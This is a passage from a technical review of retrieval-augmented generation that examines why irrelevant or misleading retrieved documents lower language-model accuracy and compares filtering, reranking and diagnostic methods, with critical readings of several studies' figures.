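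The highest-scoring heads are called intrusion heads, and by definition their support for the right answer weakens. To find where that support was lost, Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else. The first part raised the logits of distracting words and had almost no effect on the right answer. The loss came from the second part, because the heads contributed less from the question itself when the irrelevant text was present.

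In GPT-2 XL, the direct support that 20 intrusion heads gave the right answer fell by 2.95. Only 0.04 of that drop came from the irrelevant text. Most of the rest came from the words of the question, including its subject.

The fact that attention weights must sum to one explains only part of this. In Llama and Mistral, the weight that moved to the irrelevant text came almost entirely from the opening marker, and hardly any from the question. The largest loss in those two models and in Qwen came from what the attention heads took from the last token's own state, which earlier layers had already altered.

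The direct effect is also small in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same 20-head analysis accounts for 0.06 of the 1.45 fall in the right answer's logit. The heads may lower the logit further through later layers, but in Llama most of the loss must arise elsewhere.

The intrusion heads appear to be different from the entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities is among the top 20 intrusion heads. This is weak evidence, since two random sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. The positions of the heads in the network are stronger evidence, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

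#### Blocking ten heads

To test a remedy, Kukreja and colleagues then chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1 percent of all its attention heads. They left out heads that also fetch answers from useful text. At the last token, they blocked the chosen heads from attending to the context. Since a head's attention weights must still sum to one, the blocked weight moves to the question. If a head had been giving a quarter of its weight to the context, its contribution from the question grows by a third (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33).

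The table gives the share of lost accuracy that this method recovered on four tasks, averaged over models, and the share recovered by a second method described below.

| Task | Irrelevant material added | Ten heads blocked | Clean state restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Extra quantities in arithmetic problems | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | One sentence in an arithmetic problem | 58.5% | 108.8% |
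| HotpotQA | Other Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | Other medical abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

For instance, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.68 on HotpotQA with only the two supporting passages and 0.18 after the researchers added eight others. Blocking the heads raised the score to 0.47, recovering 58 percent of the loss. The heads also seem to be mostly the same from task to task. When Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search on each task, at least nine of the ten heads matched the original set.

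Several results suggest that 57 percent is a rough figure. With four added passages instead of eight, blocking the heads barely changed HotpotQA scores, and it made Qwen slightly worse. The appendix's comparison of all the methods under the same conditions gives 45.3 percent for PubMedQA, which would lower the overall average to about 52 percent. The HotpotQA and PubMedQA scores without blocking are all multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with 50 questions per condition. With 50 questions, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 7 points.

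The method also doesn't identify which text is irrelevant. When a prompt held both a useful and an irrelevant passage, blocking the heads' access to the whole context lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Blocking only the irrelevant passage requires knowing which one it is, and a developer who knows that can delete it instead. The result is therefore more useful as evidence of what causes the harm than as a practical substitute for filtering.

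#### Restoring the clean state

The second method runs the model on the prompt without the irrelevant material and saves the last token's internal state at a late layer. It then runs the full prompt and swaps in the saved state, repeating this for every token the model writes. This recovered 97.6 percent of the lost accuracy on average. On GSM-IC it recovered more than 100 percent, meaning the model did better than it had without the irrelevant material.

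This is less surprising than it looks because, in Llama-3.1-8B, the swap takes place at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished computing the next word. Copying the clean state at that point is close to copying the clean answer. The result does confirm that the harm passes through the last token's state, but the swap isn't a practical fix because it requires the clean prompt, which could be used on its own.

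#### Limits

All the main experiments used base models of about 7 billion parameters, which are trained only to continue text. Models in commercial products are trained further to follow instructions, and the one comparison with such a model is not encouraging for the remedy. Blocking ten heads in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B changed the right answer's logit by +0.006 after a short irrelevant text and by −0.017 after a long one. The changes in the base version were also tiny, at +0.009 and +0.015, although the remedy had recovered much of that version's accuracy on the four tasks.

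Kukreja and colleagues tried the state swap on arithmetic problems in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and it recovered more than all of the lost accuracy. They did not block heads in those models, so it is still unknown whether a small group of heads does the same harm there.

### One relevant document among several

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) did a correlational study of larger, instruction-trained models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, the largest with 80 billion parameters. They recorded the internal state of the last token when the prompt included a relevant document, a near-miss document, a random document or no document, and plotted the states in two dimensions.

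When the prompt contained one relevant document and three near-miss or random ones, the model's state stayed close to where it had been with the relevant document alone. Yeh and Li infer that a single relevant document anchors the model, which can then ignore the rest, and they suggest that some systems need less filtering.

The accuracy figures in the same study don't fully support this. On trivia questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, adding three near-miss documents to the relevant one lowered accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Adding three random documents lowered it by 5 and 7 points in two models and raised it by 2 in the third. In the worst case, near-misses lowered an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on questions about obscure facts from 81.0 to 57.1 percent.

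The map is probably too coarse to show such losses. It keeps only the two directions in which the states vary most, but a small movement in another direction can be enough to rank a wrong word above the right one. Yeh and Li also did not change any state to see whether the answer changed too, so their evidence for the anchoring is correlational.

Yeh and Li did find a large movement in the model's state when the only document was random, and it coincided with refusals. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 refused 97.6 percent of trivia questions after reading a random document, although it had answered all of them correctly with no document. The base version refused 3.8 percent. Yeh and Li take the movement as a sign that the model has recognized the document as useless. It could equally be the decision to refuse showing up in the state, and separating the two explanations would require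 an experiment that moves the state directly.

Random documents separated from the rest fairly early in the models, around layer 23 in Llama. Relevant and near-miss documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely on the map. If the map reflects the distinctions the model can use, random documents are easier for it to ignore, and a filter helps most by removing near-misses.

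## Methods for removing less relevant documents

Strong models mostly ignore random documents, so a filter does little good unless it also removes near-misses, which resemble the documents the task needs. The methods that need the least computation use only the scores from the original search. Others have a model read the documents, or learn which selections lead to right answers. More elaborate methods often do better, but not always, and some take longer than sending the model every document.

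### Cutting by rank or score

Top-k requires no computation beyond the search and makes the prompt's length predictable, so most systems start with it. But k is the same for every question. If k is 5, the prompt includes four unnecessary documents when one would answer the question, and omits at least two necessary ones when the answer requires seven.

A similarity threshold keeps every document that scores above a fixed value. It takes as little compute as top-k and, unlike top-k, can return nothing when the search finds no relevant documents. Liu and Shu found that unrelated texts score far higher under some encoders than under others, so a team has to set the threshold again whenever it changes its encoder.

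Adaptive-k, which Taguchi and colleagues published in 2025, sorts documents by score and removes those below the largest drop between adjacent scores. It needs no tuning, but it assumes that the largest drop separates useful documents from useless ones.

The three rules can give quite different results on the same list. The example below uses the question "What nationality was James Henry Miller's wife?" from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Candussio's master's thesis, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), also uses this question as an example. James Henry Miller was the real name of the folk singer Ewan MacColl, who married the American singer Peggy Seeger. Answering the question requires one document that connects Miller to MacColl and one that connects MacColl to Seeger. The other six documents and all the scores are invented.

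| Rank | Document | Score | Top 4 | Threshold 0.5 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry Miller, the novelist, and his wives | 0.81 | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | James Henry Miller, known as Ewan MacColl (needed) | 0.79 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | How marriage affects nationality | 0.66 | kept | kept | |
| 4 | James Miller, a Scottish architect | 0.64 | kept | kept | |
| 5 | Peggy Seeger, American wife of Ewan MacColl (needed) | 0.58 | | kept | |
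| 6 | The surname Miller | 0.52 | | kept | |
| 7 | Folk clubs in England | 0.43 | | | |
| 8 | Flour milling in Ohio | 0.40 | | | |

Only the threshold keeps both needed documents, but it also keeps four distractors. A threshold of 0.6 would have removed the Seeger article. The cut at the largest drop has the best precision, 1 in 2, but it leaves the model with a biography that describes Miller as an English folk singer and does not mention a wife, so the model may well answer "English".

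### Looking for the start of the useless tail

Song, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, look for the point in the list after which the documents are all noise. They assume that the scores of useless documents follow a smooth pattern, and that a few relevant documents among them disturb it. The method has three steps:

1. Find the bend in the curve of sorted scores, and consider only cuts near it. For a list of 100 documents, this means cuts up to 22 places away on either side.
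2. For each of these cuts, take all the scores below it and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the extreme end of a set of values.
3. Measure how badly the curve fits, and cut where the misfit is smallest.

This takes about 4 milliseconds per question, compared with 41 for testing every possible cut, and requires no training. It needs a long list because it fits the curve only if at least five scores lie below the cut. With the eight documents above, it could keep three at most and would always remove the Seeger article.

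The paper's formula for the bend picks the rank at which y − x is largest, where x is the rank divided by the length of the list and y is the score rescaled to run from 1 down to 0. Since y never rises with rank and x always does, the formula always picks rank 1. Song and colleagues probably used a different version in their program, so anyone who implements the method should check the formula.

In tests on three sets of questions, with GPT-4o writing the answers, the method's accuracy averaged 61.6 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for cutting at the largest drop and 60.4 percent for Self-Route, which uses a model to decide how much to include. The gain over cutting at the largest drop came mostly from 2Wiki, a set of questions that need several documents. There, cutting at the largest drop kept only 64 percent of the relevant documents, while the new method kept 94 percent.

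Song and colleagues did not compare the method with a fixed top-k or with keeping every document, so these results are hard to interpret. Precision was about 51 percent on all three sets and recall about 95 percent. Keeping every document gives 100 percent recall, and if half of the documents were relevant, its F1 would be 66.7, slightly above the method's 65.8 to 66.3. The method may be a good filter, or it may outperform the other methods mainly because it removes few documents.

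### Rerankers

Reranking costs one run of the second model per document, or one long run if that model orders a whole list at once.

Extracting information from scientific articles is a hard test for rerankers because all the paragraphs of an article are about the same subject. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) used 2,257 social and behavioural science articles averaging about 18,000 tokens. Each model received one finding from an article's abstract and had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, then the statistics that supported it. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four models.

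| What the model read | Hypothesis | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| The full article | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Top 5 paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Top 20 paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Best 5 of 30, chosen by a reranker | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a retriever trained for the task | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Only the right paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

With five paragraphs, the reranker raised both scores, so it was better at finding the right paragraph than the search alone. Whether any filter beat the full article depended on the task and the model. Filtering helped all four models find hypotheses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.35 on statistics with the full article and no more than 0.30 with any filter. The full article may have done well on statistics because a result often makes sense only with the paragraphs around it.

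Training the retriever helped because of how Koneru and colleagues chose the training examples. For each correct paragraph, they found the most similar other paragraph in the same article and trained the retriever to tell the two apart, which an ordinary similarity score cannot do.

The last row of the table overstates how much perfect filtering could help with statistics, because in that condition the model also received the correct hypothesis, which it otherwise had to find itself.

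### Asking a language model to choose

A general language model can also judge the documents. The system can ask it about each document separately, which takes one run per document, or show it the whole list and ask for the best few. *MAIN-RAG* (2025), which uses several model "agents" as a filter, argues for such a step because models often fail to reject irrelevant content while answering. Judging one document at a time is easier than answering from all of them, and the experiment by Lee, Eo and colleagues showed that even a small model can do it usefully.

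How many documents to keep and which ones to keep are two decisions, and Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) tested them separately in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether it needed two, three or four documents. In one condition, the system kept that many of the top-ranked documents. In another, it retrieved five documents and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, picked the predicted number from them. The table gives exact-match scores.

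| Selection | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.177 | 0.601 | 0.488 |
| Top k, with k predicted | 0.162 | 0.619 | 0.486 |
| Model picks k of the 5, with k predicted | 0.199 | 0.625 | 0.529 |
| Model picks and also decides how many | 0.171 | | |
| Perfect choice from the 5, with k predicted | 0.216 | | |

Predicting only the number of documents to keep did worse than always keeping 5 on two of the three datasets. Even the true number did worse when Iratni and colleagues tested it on MuSiQue with a different search method, scoring 0.128 against 0.141 for the top 5. With the true number, a question that needs two documents gets only two, so a single ranking mistake leaves out one of them.

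Having the model pick the documents beat using the top 5 documents on all three datasets, and on MuSiQue it achieved a little over half the gain of a perfect choice. When the model also decided how many to keep, results were worse than with no filter. The answers were written by Flan-T5-XL, a 2022 model that is easily distracted. Adding one distractor to the needed documents lowered its score on two-step questions by more than 26 percent, so a current model would probably gain less from the same filter.

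### Learning from which answers come out right

All the methods so far judge documents by how relevant they look. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, give a reason to judge them by how they affect the model's answers instead. They found cases in which a model answered correctly when given any one of several passages alone, but incorrectly when given all of them together. A filter that rates each document separately can't detect this.

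LDAR trains a small network to choose which passages a particular model should read. The network's only input is the similarity scores of all the passages. It outputs two numbers between 0 and 1 that mark the bottom and top of a band in the sorted list. With 200 passages sorted from lowest to highest score, a band from 0.80 to 0.95 keeps passages 160 to 190 and drops the ten best matches as well as the 159 worst. The model answers using the passages in the band, and GPT-4o grades the answer. Training makes the network more likely to choose a similar band for similar scores if the answer is right, and makes no change for that example if it is wrong.

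The network trained badly when it chose each passage separately, because there were too many possible combinations to explore, and it settled on keeping everything. This is a reason to have it choose a band of passages instead, even though that sounds cruder.

Shim and colleagues tested the method with five open and four closed models on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The scores below are averages over four tasks: finding a fact, reasoning, comparing parts of a text, and declining to answer when the text lacks the answer. The times are in seconds per question on the fact-finding task.

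| Method | Score, open models | Score, closed models | Time, open models | Time, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Largest drop | 41.1 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| bge reranker, 5 kept | 54.7 | 64.4 | 18.4 | 22.6 |
| RankZephyr reranker, 5 kept | 51.2 | 59.5 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Everything | 43.7 | 70.0 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| LDAR | 61.6 | 76.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

LDAR scored highest with both open and closed models. It used 25 percent of the full text with open models and 52 percent with closed ones, although its training did not penalize length. Cutting at the largest drop did worse than sending everything. With the closed models, the rerankers were slower than sending everything and also less accurate, partly because they kept only five passages. The gap between open and closed models is relevant to how much text to include when context is abundant, which is a separate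 question from how to choose it.

LDAR needs at least a few hundred questions with known answers, and its network has to be retrained for each model. Its advantage shrank on questions from a different benchmark. On one set, with closed models, it scored 61.0, compared with 59.0 for sending everything. It also can't distinguish two passages with the same score, since it doesn't read them.

Shim and colleagues could not train their filtering network on the task of declining to answer, because the network learned to pass useless text to the model, which reliably made it decline. When they trained the network on fact-finding instead, closed models declined correctly 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent with the bge reranker. Any filter trained on outcomes will learn whatever behavior scores well, so the training questions need to resemble the real ones.

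### Removing single sentences

Removing whole documents also removes any useful sentences they contain, and it leaves irrelevant sentences in the documents that remain. FILCO (Wang, Araki and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to pass on only the useful sentences of each retrieved passage. To make training examples, they counted a sentence as useful if it contained the answer, shared many words with the target output, or raised the probability that a language model would produce that output.

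Later methods, such as ContextCite, use the answering model itself to find the useful sentences, without separate training. Candussio uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the model's representation of a word changed slightly, and keeps the sentences that influence the output most. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, far fewer passes than removing sentences one by one, but it requires access to the model's parameters. Like ContextCite, it tends to keep the sentence that led to a wrong answer.

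The thesis gives the model only the two supporting paragraphs for each HotpotQA question, so the filter removes sentences from text that is already relevant. The thesis does not test whether such a filter can reject distracting documents.

Removing sentences can also make the remaining ones lose their meaning. One HotpotQA paragraph says that the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, and the next sentence begins "Founded in 1934, the company owns" and gives the number of hotels. That sentence answers a question about how many hotels the Oberoi Group runs, but it doesn't name the company. A filter can avoid this problem by also keeping the sentence before each one it selects, though this makes the prompt longer.

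### Removing duplicates before the search

A collection often contains the same text several times, especially if the program that splits documents lets neighbouring pieces overlap. Three copies of one paragraph can then fill three places in a top-5 list. Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering*, remove such pieces from the index before anyone asks a question. Their preferred rule treats two pieces as duplicates if they mention exactly the same people, places, organizations and dates. They report that this shrinks the index by 25 to 36 percent with little loss.

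Their measures cover retrieval but not answers. Their tables list the share of the index removed and compare the words in the five retrieved pieces with those in a reference passage. Precision is the share of retrieved words that occur in the passage, recall is the share of the passage's words that the search retrieved, and a third column combines the two. In one setup, with pieces of up to 400 tokens, the rule removed 37 percent of the index and recall rose from 0.805 to 0.863, probably because copies no longer crowded out other pieces. On a set of Wikipedia questions with shorter pieces, it removed 36 percent and recall fell from 0.809 to 0.735.

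Two other parts of the tables are unreliable. The first is the control, in which Berdyugina and colleagues removed pieces at random. Recall after removing 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the index is 0.72, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.18 in table after table, for different collections and different ways of splitting them. These numbers are exactly 0.9 times the share of the index left, so they look calculated from a formula rather than measured. The second is the "oracle" column, which should give the highest recall that any five pieces could reach. In the setup where recall was 0.863, the oracle is 0.545, which is impossible for an upper limit.

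In that same setup, removing only word-for-word duplicates shrank the index by 22 percent and left recall slightly higher, at 0.817. Removing exact copies takes little computation and loses no information, but removing pieces that merely mention the same names needs to be tested on real answers first.

### What a filter can't tell from one document

Near-misses get past similarity filters because similarity mostly measures topic. In the Miller example, the article on the novelist Henry Miller scores highest because it is about a man called Miller and his wives. A reranker would probably move it down, since it can compare the full names. But Amiraz and colleagues found that the distractors that remain after reranking tend to be more misleading, so a reranked list with few distractors may still mislead the model.

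The opposite error is to remove a document that looks irrelevant but links two others. The Seeger article has the answer, "American", but it calls her husband Ewan MacColl and never mentions James Henry Miller. No reranker can identify the article as relevant by comparing it with the question alone, unless the reranker has already learned who MacColl was. The Miller biography has the right name but not the answer.

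Some evaluations reward this error. Song and colleagues count a document as relevant only if it contains the answer's exact words. The Miller biography doesn't, so a filter that removes it gets a better precision score even though the question can't be answered without it.

There are two ways to avoid removing linking documents. One is to show the whole list to a single model, as Iratni and colleagues did with Mistral Nemo, so that it can detect that MacColl appears in both articles. The other is to search in steps, first for Miller and then, once the model has found his stage name, for MacColl's wife. The second search would rank the Seeger article near the top, so a simple filter would keep it.

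### Is filtering hard in principle?

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that these failures are inherent to small retrievers and rerankers, so the large model that writes the answer has to do the filtering. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognize that "exhausted" is relevant, a model must connect at least three things: the word itself, its subject, Bob, and the question about how Bob feels. But attention compares words only in pairs. They cite a theorem by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that a model must grow as its input gets longer if it has to detect certain three-way relations.

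They argue that fine-tuning that large model is also difficult, because filtering requires training to sharply lower its attention to irrelevant words without changing the balance among relevant ones. They prove that keeping each attention weight within a fraction ε of its ideal value requires the adjustment to vary among relevant words by no more than about ln(1/(1 − ε)). For a tolerance of 5 percent, this is about 0.05, so the adjustment must be nearly constant for all relevant words and strongly negative for the rest. They propose passing the adjustment through a function that levels off, which gives relevant words a similar boost.

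The theorem is weaker support than it seems. Sanford and colleagues describe the hard three-way task as rare in practice and give natural variants that attention handles efficiently. A model with several layers can also split a three-way relation into pairs, for example by attaching "exhausted" to Bob in one layer and comparing the result with the question in a later one. The bge reranker in the LDAR experiments has 24 layers, and the argument does not show that it is too small for sentences like the one about Bob. For dense retrieval, a simpler and better explanation is that it converts the document into numbers before it receives the question.

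The experiments don't test the claim about filters either. Liu and colleagues gave the model all the needed documents plus three distractors from a search, and compared ways of fine-tuning the model that answers, not retrievers, rerankers or other filters. One of these was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.2 percent without training, 72.0 percent after LoRA, and 74.2 percent with the new function. LoRA, which is badly suited to the task according to the theory, therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. The new function made a clear difference on ASQA, a set of questions with long answers, where LoRA barely helped.

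In the same study, putting the question before the documents raised the untrained Llama's average from 48.1 to 52.3 percent, and GPT-4o also improved on all five sets. A model processes a prompt from left to right, so when the question comes last, the model can't use it while processing the documents. Moving the question takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to try it before building a filter.

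Filtering remains hard because a document's relevance can depend on another document that the filter hasn't seen, and its usefulness depends on what the model already knows. Neither problem is caused by the filter's size.

### Telling a bad filter from a bad retriever

When a needed document is missing from the prompt, either the search didn't find it or the filter removed it. Comparing recall before and after filtering shows which happened. This requires a set of questions for which someone has identified the needed documents. Suppose a team has 200 such questions, retrieves 50 documents for each, filters them down to 5, and gets the following invented results.

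| Needed documents | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not all among the 50 | 60 | 9 |
| All among the 50, but not all among the 5 | 24 | 6 |
| All among the 5 | 116 | 87 |

Recall is 70 percent (140 of 200) before the cut and 58 percent (116 of 200) after it. When the model has everything it needs, it answers 75 percent of questions correctly. At that rate, a filter that lost nothing would add 12 correct answers among the 24 questions in the middle row, raising the total there from 6 to 18. A search that missed nothing would add 36 among the 60 questions in the top row, from 9 to 45, if the filter then kept what it found. This team should work on its search first, and a less strict filter would help only a little.

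Choosing better among the retrieved documents can help much less than retrieving all the needed ones. On MuSiQue, Iratni and colleagues measured a score of 0.177 with five retrieved documents, and a perfect choice among those five would have raised it only to 0.216. In a separate simulation where the five always included every needed document, the score was 0.481.

The measure should be the number of questions for which every needed document was found, not the average share of documents found. For the Miller question, finding one of the two articles gives 50 percent recall, but the question can't be answered without both.

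The same method works for comparing two versions of a filter. Koneru and colleagues sorted their articles by whether a change made the pipeline gain, keep, lose or still miss the right paragraph. Results improved mostly in articles where the new version found a paragraph the old one had missed, and worsened where it dropped one the old version had found. A change that gains 30 documents and loses 25 appears to make little difference on average, but the 25 losses may have one cause that is easy to fix.

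That leaves the 29 questions in the bottom row that the model got wrong even though its prompt contained every needed document. Running them again with only the needed documents shows whether the remaining distractors caused the errors. If the answers are still wrong, no filter can correct them.

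## Deciding what to remove when context is scarce

Sometimes a search returns three documents because only three exist. If one of them looks irrelevant, there is a good argument for removing it and another for keeping it.

The argument for removing the document is that it makes up a third of what the model reads, and only two others can correct it. In a longer prompt, several documents may repeat the right answer, and even one relevant document helps make the model's output more reliable. A set of three may contain neither repeated right answers nor a relevant document.

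The argument for keeping a document that covers only part of the question is that, in a small set, it can contain the only available evidence.

### A keep-or-drop rule

The following rule is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Suppose that a document supplies missing evidence with probability p, and that this raises the chance of a right answer by g. Otherwise it distracts the model and lowers that chance by d. The expected change from keeping it is

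p × g − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p > d / (g + d).

Suppose g is 0.40, near the middle of the gains Levy and colleagues measured when models received only the supporting paragraphs. For a mild distractor, d might be 0.03, about what a small Llama lost to a weak distractor in tests by Amiraz and colleagues. The threshold is then 0.03/0.43, or 7 percent. For a misleading near-miss, d might be 0.15, the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo switched to a wrong answer after one related text in a study by Wu and colleagues. The threshold is then 0.15/0.55, or 27 percent.

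The evidence has to be missing from the other documents, so p is lower than the chance that the document contains it. Take a document with a 0.3 chance of holding the evidence. If the others hold it with probability 0.2, then p is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If there are many others and they hold it with probability 0.9, p is only 0.03. (This assumes that the two chances are independent, which they won't be if the documents come from the same source.)

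| Other documents | p | Expected change if d = 0.03 | Expected change if d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.24 | +7 points | −2 points |
| Many | 0.03 | −2 points | −13 points |

The mild distractor is worth keeping in the small set and dropping from the large one. The misleading near-miss is worth dropping from both, but in the small set a slightly different guess at p or d would reverse the decision.

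A team can measure p by taking questions with labelled evidence and counting how often the document at each rank contains a needed fact that none of the others contains. If the fourth-ranked document does so for 9 of 100 questions, its p is 9 percent.

The value of d is harder to determine, because a document can only spoil an answer that the model would otherwise have got right. If the question is about a company's own contracts and the other two documents don't answer it, the model would almost never be right without the document. Both d and the threshold are then close to zero, and nearly any document is worth keeping. If the question is general knowledge that the model could have answered alone, d can be large. Scarcity therefore always raises p, but it raises d only when the model could have answered correctly without the document.

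### One bad document among three or five

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how much false passages harm a model's answers when the prompt contains only a few passages. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from three retrieved passages, and a program edited some of them to state something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The model lost 35.7 percent of the answers it had gotten right with clean passages when one passage was false, 54.0 percent when two were, and 72.0 percent when all three were. When the program found nothing to edit, the loss was 0.4 percent.

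These figures support removal but overstate its benefit, because each edit both added a false claim and took out the true passage. Removing the false passage would undo only the first change. The test also had only 37 distinct questions, so the 95 percent interval for one false passage is wide, from 25 to 48 percent.

Near-misses did far less harm in a larger test. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, giving them five passages per question. In the clean version, people had marked all five passages as supporting the answer. In the degraded version, two of the five were near-misses. Exact match on the questions that the models answered fell only from 56.9 to 54.9 percent.

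The degraded version still contained all the evidence, because each question had only one or two supporting passages and Setiawan filled the remaining places by repeating them. The result therefore doesn't show that thinner context hardly matters. The two-point drop measures d when the evidence is in the prompt, and it comes to about one point per near-miss.

The same near-misses did more harm when the prompt told the models to decline if the context was insufficient. With the near-misses added, the models declined 8.7 percent of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean version, compared with 2.2 percent without the instruction.

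Setiawan also tested passages that supported a wrong answer. With five near-misses and the instruction to decline, the models answered at most 1 percent of questions. When one of the five was replaced by a supporting passage whose answer had been changed to another plausible name or number, they answered 41.6 percent. Over all the prompts tested, 59.6 percent of such answers repeated the planted error and 4.3 percent were right. Like the sentence about Munich, the altered passage would pass a relevance filter.

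Checking answers against the model's own memory catches more of these errors, but it also leaves more questions unanswered when the passages are clean. In one version, the model answered a second time without documents, and the system declined to answer if the two answers conflicted. The share of misleading questions answered fell to 13.3 percent, but the share of questions answered from clean passages also fell, from 79.3 to 33.4 percent.

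### Documents that hold part of the answer

Even in a small set, documents that don't settle the question can be worth keeping. In a study of sufficient context by Joren and colleagues, leading models of 2024 still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the context for each question was sufficient. In an earlier check against people's labels on 115 deliberately difficult cases, it was right 93 percent of the time.

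Some of these answers came from memory and some from luck, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But Joren and colleagues report that many remained after they excluded the questions a model could answer without documents. In one example, the question is which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to find the name in the document and recall the role from memory.

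In the terms of the rule, such a document has a substantial g although it does not contain the answer.

Filters differ greatly in how much evidence they lose. *NeocorRAG* (2026) tested one that removed an average of 1.48 documents per question, 1.44 of them irrelevant. Recall after filtering was 80.61 percent, versus 46.85 percent for a comparable earlier method. A team with fifty documents might still find the answer after losing half of the relevant ones, because some repeat each other, but a team with only three documents would often lose it.

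*AuthTrace* (2026), which tests questions about the collected writings of single authors, also found that retrieving more of the evidence mattered more than keeping out irrelevant passages. As the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 10 to 15, a smaller share of them supported the answer, but the answers kept improving. In the main comparison, answer quality had a correlation of 0.96 with evidence recall and −0.39 with precision, though the interval for precision included zero. A single author's writings return to the same themes, so the extra passages were mostly near-misses, but the added evidence still outweighed them.

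### Answering when the evidence is weak

Keeping partial documents makes models more likely to answer questions they should decline. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. The rate fell from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o and from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model that declines every question is probably reacting to the wording of its prompt, so Gemini's drop is weak evidence about the effect of documents. But all three models declined less often with documents, and wrong answers were common when the context was insufficient.

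Declining whenever the context is insufficient would discard the 35 to 62 percent of answers that are right, so Joren and colleagues used both the sufficiency judgment and the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were wrong. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was above a chosen level. Among the answers given, the share that were right rose by 2 to 10 percent. It did not rise for the smallest model on the hardest dataset, where the sufficiency judgment added no information. To save computation, the system judged sufficiency separately for each 1,600-token piece of the context, so it would miss a case like Bob and Alice if the two facts fell into different pieces.

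A simpler remedy is to tell the model to stay within its documents. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 cases in which a user asks three things at once and the documents usually cover only one or two of them. Without such an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama did so on 90 percent. An instruction to answer only from the documents and say what they did not cover cut these rates to 0 and 6 percent. However, the Llama then withheld 7 percent of the answers that the documents did contain.

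The remaining errors were small exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A stronger judge model found added claims of this kind in 17 percent of Claude's covered answers and 19 percent of the Llama's, while the original judge had found them in 2 and 8 percent. The study is a pilot by one person, but the main effect is too large for that to matter much.

Mohammadi's count of unsupported claims includes true ones. So the instruction helps if the goal is to report what the documents say, but it can hurt if the goal is a correct answer. Fasolino's system had a similar instruction. When the three passages were true but off-topic, the model declined to answer all 147 times, although it answered 83.7 percent of the same questions correctly when it had no passages and could use its own knowledge.

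A team that minds wrong answers more than missing ones has to count the wrong ones in d. Setiawan's misleading passage barely reduced the number of right answers, because the models declined to answer without it. But if a right answer scores 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −1, the passage lowered the average score by nearly 0.4. With g still at 0.40, the threshold for keeping such a document rises to about half.

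### Small models can lose answers they knew

Documents can harm small models' answers so much that even a perfect filter would leave the system worse off than no search. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested this with models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. For four of them, Pandey first asked every question without documents and sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly ("known") and the rest ("unknown"). Pandey then asked the questions again with documents.

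With passages from an ordinary search, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 51.2 percent of its known answers and gained right answers to 8.0 percent of the unknown questions. Since it had known 18.5 percent of the answers, the net effect on exact match was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points.

This applies the keep-or-drop rule to a whole set of documents. With these gains and losses, the search would have improved accuracy overall only if the model could answer fewer than 13.5 percent of the questions correctly without it.

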